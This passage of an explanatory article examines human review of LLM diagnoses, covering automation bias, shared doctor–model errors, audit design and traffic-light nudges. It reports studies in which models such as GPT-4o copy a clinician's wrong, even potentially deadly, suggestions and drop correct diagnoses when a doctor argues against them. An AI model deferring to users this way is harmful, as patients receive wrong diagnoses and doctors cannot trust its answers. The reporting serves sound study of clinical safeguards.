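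In one version, the clinician was an expert whose differential included the correct diagnosis. The models then included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 improved. In the adversarial version, the clinician's differential omitted the correct diagnosis. The models then included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21.

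The average for prompts in which the expert had written the right answer is harder to interpret than the adversarial average, because a model that just copied the list would have scored 100 percent. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate better reasoning from copying. In the adversarial test, the models lost correct diagnoses that they had found on their own.

The clinician's mistake affected some models much more than others. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points. GPT-5 lost 10.4 with its reasoning turned off and between 1.7 and 4.4 with more reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing at its strongest setting. GPT-4o also repeated 77.8 percent of the clinician's suggestions that expert raters had judged capable of causing death.

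Lopez and colleagues then tested what happens when a doctor argues against the model's diagnosis. GPT-4o switched from a wrong diagnosis every time the doctor argued for the right one, but it also switched from the right diagnosis 97 percent of the time when the doctor argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning switched from wrong to right about 27 percent of the time and from right to wrong 6 to 7 percent of the time.

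GPT-4o changes its answer under challenge about as often when it is right as when it is wrong, so a doctor learns almost nothing from the change. GPT-5 with reasoning changes its answer about four times as often when it is wrong as when it is right, so a change is some evidence for the doctor's view. But it also keeps its wrong answer after nearly three-quarters of good corrections. A doctor can overrule it, but may wrongly take the unchanged answer as a sign that it is right.

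Some precautions take little effort. Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident restored the correct diagnoses that GPT-5 had lost, without reducing the benefit of expert input. The researchers also ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This reduced the repetition of potentially deadly suggestions from 32.1 to 5.3 percent on average, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps.

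The advice that doctors form an opinion first protects their independence, but sharing that opinion with the model can make its answer less independent. Amoei and colleagues cite a later analysis of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues. When the model answered after the clinician, it repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent when it answered first.

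The doctor can avoid both problems by writing down a diagnosis before consulting the model and giving it only the findings. For the 48-year-old, the prompt would include the flight, the suitcase and the sharp pain, but not "probably a pulled muscle". If both then name a clot, their agreement is stronger evidence than if one had seen the other's answer.

### Errors that doctor and model share

Even two opinions formed separately can be wrong about the same patients. Amoei and colleagues argue that a second reader reduces errors only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the first. Doctors and models may fail on different cases, since tiredness affects doctors but not models, while models invent references and can change their answers when someone reorders the same facts. Their errors may still overlap, because models learn from text that doctors wrote and some patients are hard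 for anyone to diagnose.

Checks developed independently can still fail on the same cases. The paper cites a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 versions of a program, all written independently by different people. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than chance would predict. In breast screening, lesions that are hard for radiologists also tend to be hard for AI. More encouragingly, a 2025 study of 2,133 written cases found that doctors' errors differed more from LLMs' errors than one LLM's errors differed from another's.

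The researchers propose that each hospital measure the overlap on its own cases before it adopts a model. Clinicians diagnose each case without help, the model diagnoses it from the same information, and evaluators mark both against a reference standard. The paper illustrates the results with invented figures for 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
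| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The model could help in the 80 cases where only the clinician is wrong, but it could mislead in the 60 where only the model is wrong. In the remaining 15, neither can be relied on to correct the other.

Clinicians are wrong in 9.5 percent of these cases and the model in 7.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 percent of cases (0.095 × 0.075), or about seven patients. Both are actually wrong for 15 patients, about twice as many.

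The table also gives a rough limit on what review can achieve. Of the 75 cases the model gets wrong, clinicians working alone would also get 15 wrong. A reviewer who ignored the model's answer and diagnosed each patient afresh would therefore still be wrong in 20 percent of these cases, and automation bias can only raise that rate. By this standard, the reviewers in the opening example, who miss 30 percent of the model's errors, would be doing quite well.

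The limit is approximate, because two wrong answers can differ. If the model diagnoses muscle strain and the doctor diagnoses pneumonia in a patient with a torn aorta, the case counts as a shared error, but the disagreement could prompt someone to look again. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending such disagreements to a second clinician who has not seen the case. The most dangerous cases are those where the doctor and the model make the same wrong diagnosis, because no disagreement prompts a second look.

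The proposed audit is hard to carry out because it needs so many cases. Suppose a hospital rejects any model whose shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected by chance, and treats the audit as inconclusive if it has too few cases to be sure. The researchers calculate that, at the error rates in the example, a model whose errors are independent of the doctors' would pass only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 percent of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals can have experts confirm the diagnosis in 20,000 cases, let alone repeat the work after every important update to the model, as the paper recommends.

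A smaller audit could still be useful if the hospital did not require a strict pass mark. The hospital could read fifteen shared errors one by one, and if six of them were missed clots, it would know which patients need a different safeguard. The paper reports no such audit of a real hospital, and its researchers know of no hospital that has published one.

### Time, attention and a traffic light

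A reviewer who could catch an error may still not look for it. For example, the specialists who received PreA's reports spent only about 15 seconds on each one. Both legal systems partly address this problem. The FDA excludes urgent decisions from its exemption, and Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither sets a minimum review time.

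Reviewers' attention can be directed to the cases that need it, as an alternative to giving them more time for every case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial by the team that ran the earlier experiment with planted errors. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

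The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also received a two-part "nudge". The first part was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, included so that participants would not expect too much or too little of it. The second was a rating of the recommendation for each case, shown as a number and a red, amber or green traffic light, and based on the average judgement of three LLMs from different families.

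Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three flawed recommendations, the gain on those vignettes would be about 15 points. Qazi and colleagues suggest the method could preserve clinicians' judgement on a large scale, because software can produce the ratings automatically.

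The trial is good evidence that the combined nudge helped, though the interval includes small effects. It cannot show which part of the nudge helped. The traffic light reminded physicians to be careful, but it also gave them new information, because three other models had in effect reviewed ChatGPT's answer. A physician who became suspicious after a low rating may have relied on the rating rather than examining the case, and so trusted four models instead of one.

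This matters when the models share an error. If all three raters also miss a torn aorta, the light stays green and the physician has less reason to look further. People had designed the planted errors so that a trained doctor could spot them in the team's earlier trial, so other models may have detected them more easily than the errors LLMs make naturally. Half of the recommendations in the new trial were wrong, whereas in a clinic where 95 percent are right, doctors would see mostly green lights and might stop checking the reasons behind them.

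A fairer test of the traffic light would use mistakes the model made itself, at the rate it normally makes them. It would also include a group that received the same general warning but no case-specific rating, to show how much of the gain came from the other models' assessments.

### When the model does better alone

The strongest argument against universal review is that it can make the results worse. A reviewer can turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one, and has more opportunities to do so as the model improves. Let e be the model's error rate, m the share of its errors that reviewers fail to correct, and o the share of its correct answers that they wrongly overturn. The error rate after review is

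e × m + (1 − e) × o.

Suppose again that the model errs in 10 percent of cases, and that reviewers overturn 5 percent of its correct answers, which introduces new errors in 4.5 percent of cases. If reviewers miss 30 percent of the model's errors, another 3 percent of patients are left with a wrong diagnosis, and the total of 7.5 percent is better than the model alone. If they miss 80 percent, the total rises to 12.5 percent, which is worse than no review.

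The more accurate a model is, the harder it is for human review to reduce errors. If a model errs in 2 percent of cases and reviewers correct 70 percent of those errors, review reduces total errors only if reviewers overturn fewer than about 1.4 percent of the model's correct answers. For a model that errs in 10 percent of cases, with the same correction rate, the limit is about 7.8 percent.

The best-known evidence for this concern is a trial by Goh and colleagues, run for a month from late November 2023. The LLM alone scored well above the physicians, and access to it barely improved their scores. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the model is old and the physicians used the chatbot as they pleased rather than reviewing a finished diagnosis. In a later trial by Everett and colleagues, the model alone again outscored the clinicians who worked with it. Amoei and colleagues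 also cite a 2026 meta-analysis in which teams of clinicians and LLMs did not reliably outperform the better of the two.

A newer trial tested a diagnostic copilot using GPT-4o in Madrid in spring 2025, with less clear results. Cusacovich and colleagues measured how often the doctors and the assistant included the correct diagnosis among up to three suggestions. The assisted doctors' odds of success were 1.24 times the assistant's, but the confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44. The trial therefore does not show whether the doctors raised or lowered the assistant's accuracy.

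The doctors appear to do less well when only their first choice is considered, by a rough count from the published figures. In the 140 consultations where doctors could see the assistant's advice, its leading suggestion was right in 89, and the doctors put the same diagnosis first in 73 of those. They were right in 79 consultations overall, so they seem to have rejected 16 correct suggestions and found the right diagnosis in only about six of the 51 cases where the suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was hidden, doctors found the right diagnosis in about 14 of the 47 cases where it was wrong.

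This count fits the idea that seeing a wrong answer makes a doctor less likely to find the right one. But the researchers did not report this comparison, and it assumes that doctors who agreed with a correct suggestion were always marked correct. The assistant may have helped the least accurate doctors most. The quarter with the lowest unaided accuracy gained 34.8 points, while the highest quarter showed no clear change. Chance probably exaggerates this difference, as it does the one between hard and easy cases.

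### What the averages leave out

Defenders of review can answer that these comparisons favour the model, because whoever wrote the vignette has already picked out the relevant facts. In a clinic, the doctor might notice that the 48-year-old is grey and sweating, or find that pressing on the chest reproduces the pain, and the model would have neither finding unless someone entered it. The models Bean and colleagues tested also did much better with a full written scenario than with what people told them.

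This is a good reason not to apply a score from vignettes to an unsupervised clinic. It is a stronger reason to have a doctor examine the patient than to have one read the model's note at a desk, because a doctor at a desk is missing the same facts as the model. The Madrid trial used spoken consultations, which are closer to practice, but its patients were also simulated.

Another defence of human checks is that someone must be accountable for the diagnosis. A patient can question a doctor, and a licensing board can investigate one. A person who has to answer for a decision may also take more care over it. But a hospital that gives a doctor 15 seconds per case and then blames the doctor for a missed clot has made someone accountable without providing a working check. A hospital can also make someone responsible for the whole system, with the job of monitoring its errors and the power to switch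 it off. Amoei and colleagues recommend this as well as reviewing cases.

The defence based on rare, severe errors is more persuasive. Average accuracy counts a missed muscle strain and a missed aortic dissection as one error each. Suppose a model working alone makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, two of them potentially deadly, while the same model with a reviewer makes 70 errors, one of them potentially deadly. If a potentially deadly error counts as 100 units of harm and any other error as one, the model alone causes 248 units (48 + 200) and the reviewed model causes 169 (69 + 100). In this example, review lowers accuracy but is still worth having because it reduces total harm.

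The trials are too small to show whether reviewers catch the deadly errors. The doctors who reviewed g-AMIE's work added missing urgent referrals, but they also worsened more of its differentials than they improved. If one case in 100 involves a serious harm, an evaluator needs about 1,000 confirmed cases to expect ten such harms. Amoei and colleagues describe even that many as enough only to detect a problem, not to measure it precisely.

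If severe errors are the main reason for review, a hospital could concentrate its reviewers' time on the cases most likely to contain them. Amoei and colleagues propose sending reviewers cases with rare, atypical or dangerous presentations, and those in which the model cites unsupported sources or changes its answer when asked again. For the 48-year-old, sudden chest pain with breathlessness would trigger a full review, whatever diagnosis the model gave. The model's confidence would be a poor trigger, since AMIE's confidence in the Boston study was unrelated to its accuracy. The hospital would also need to review a random sample of the remaining cases, because a patient with a clot who reports only a sore calf might not trigger a review.
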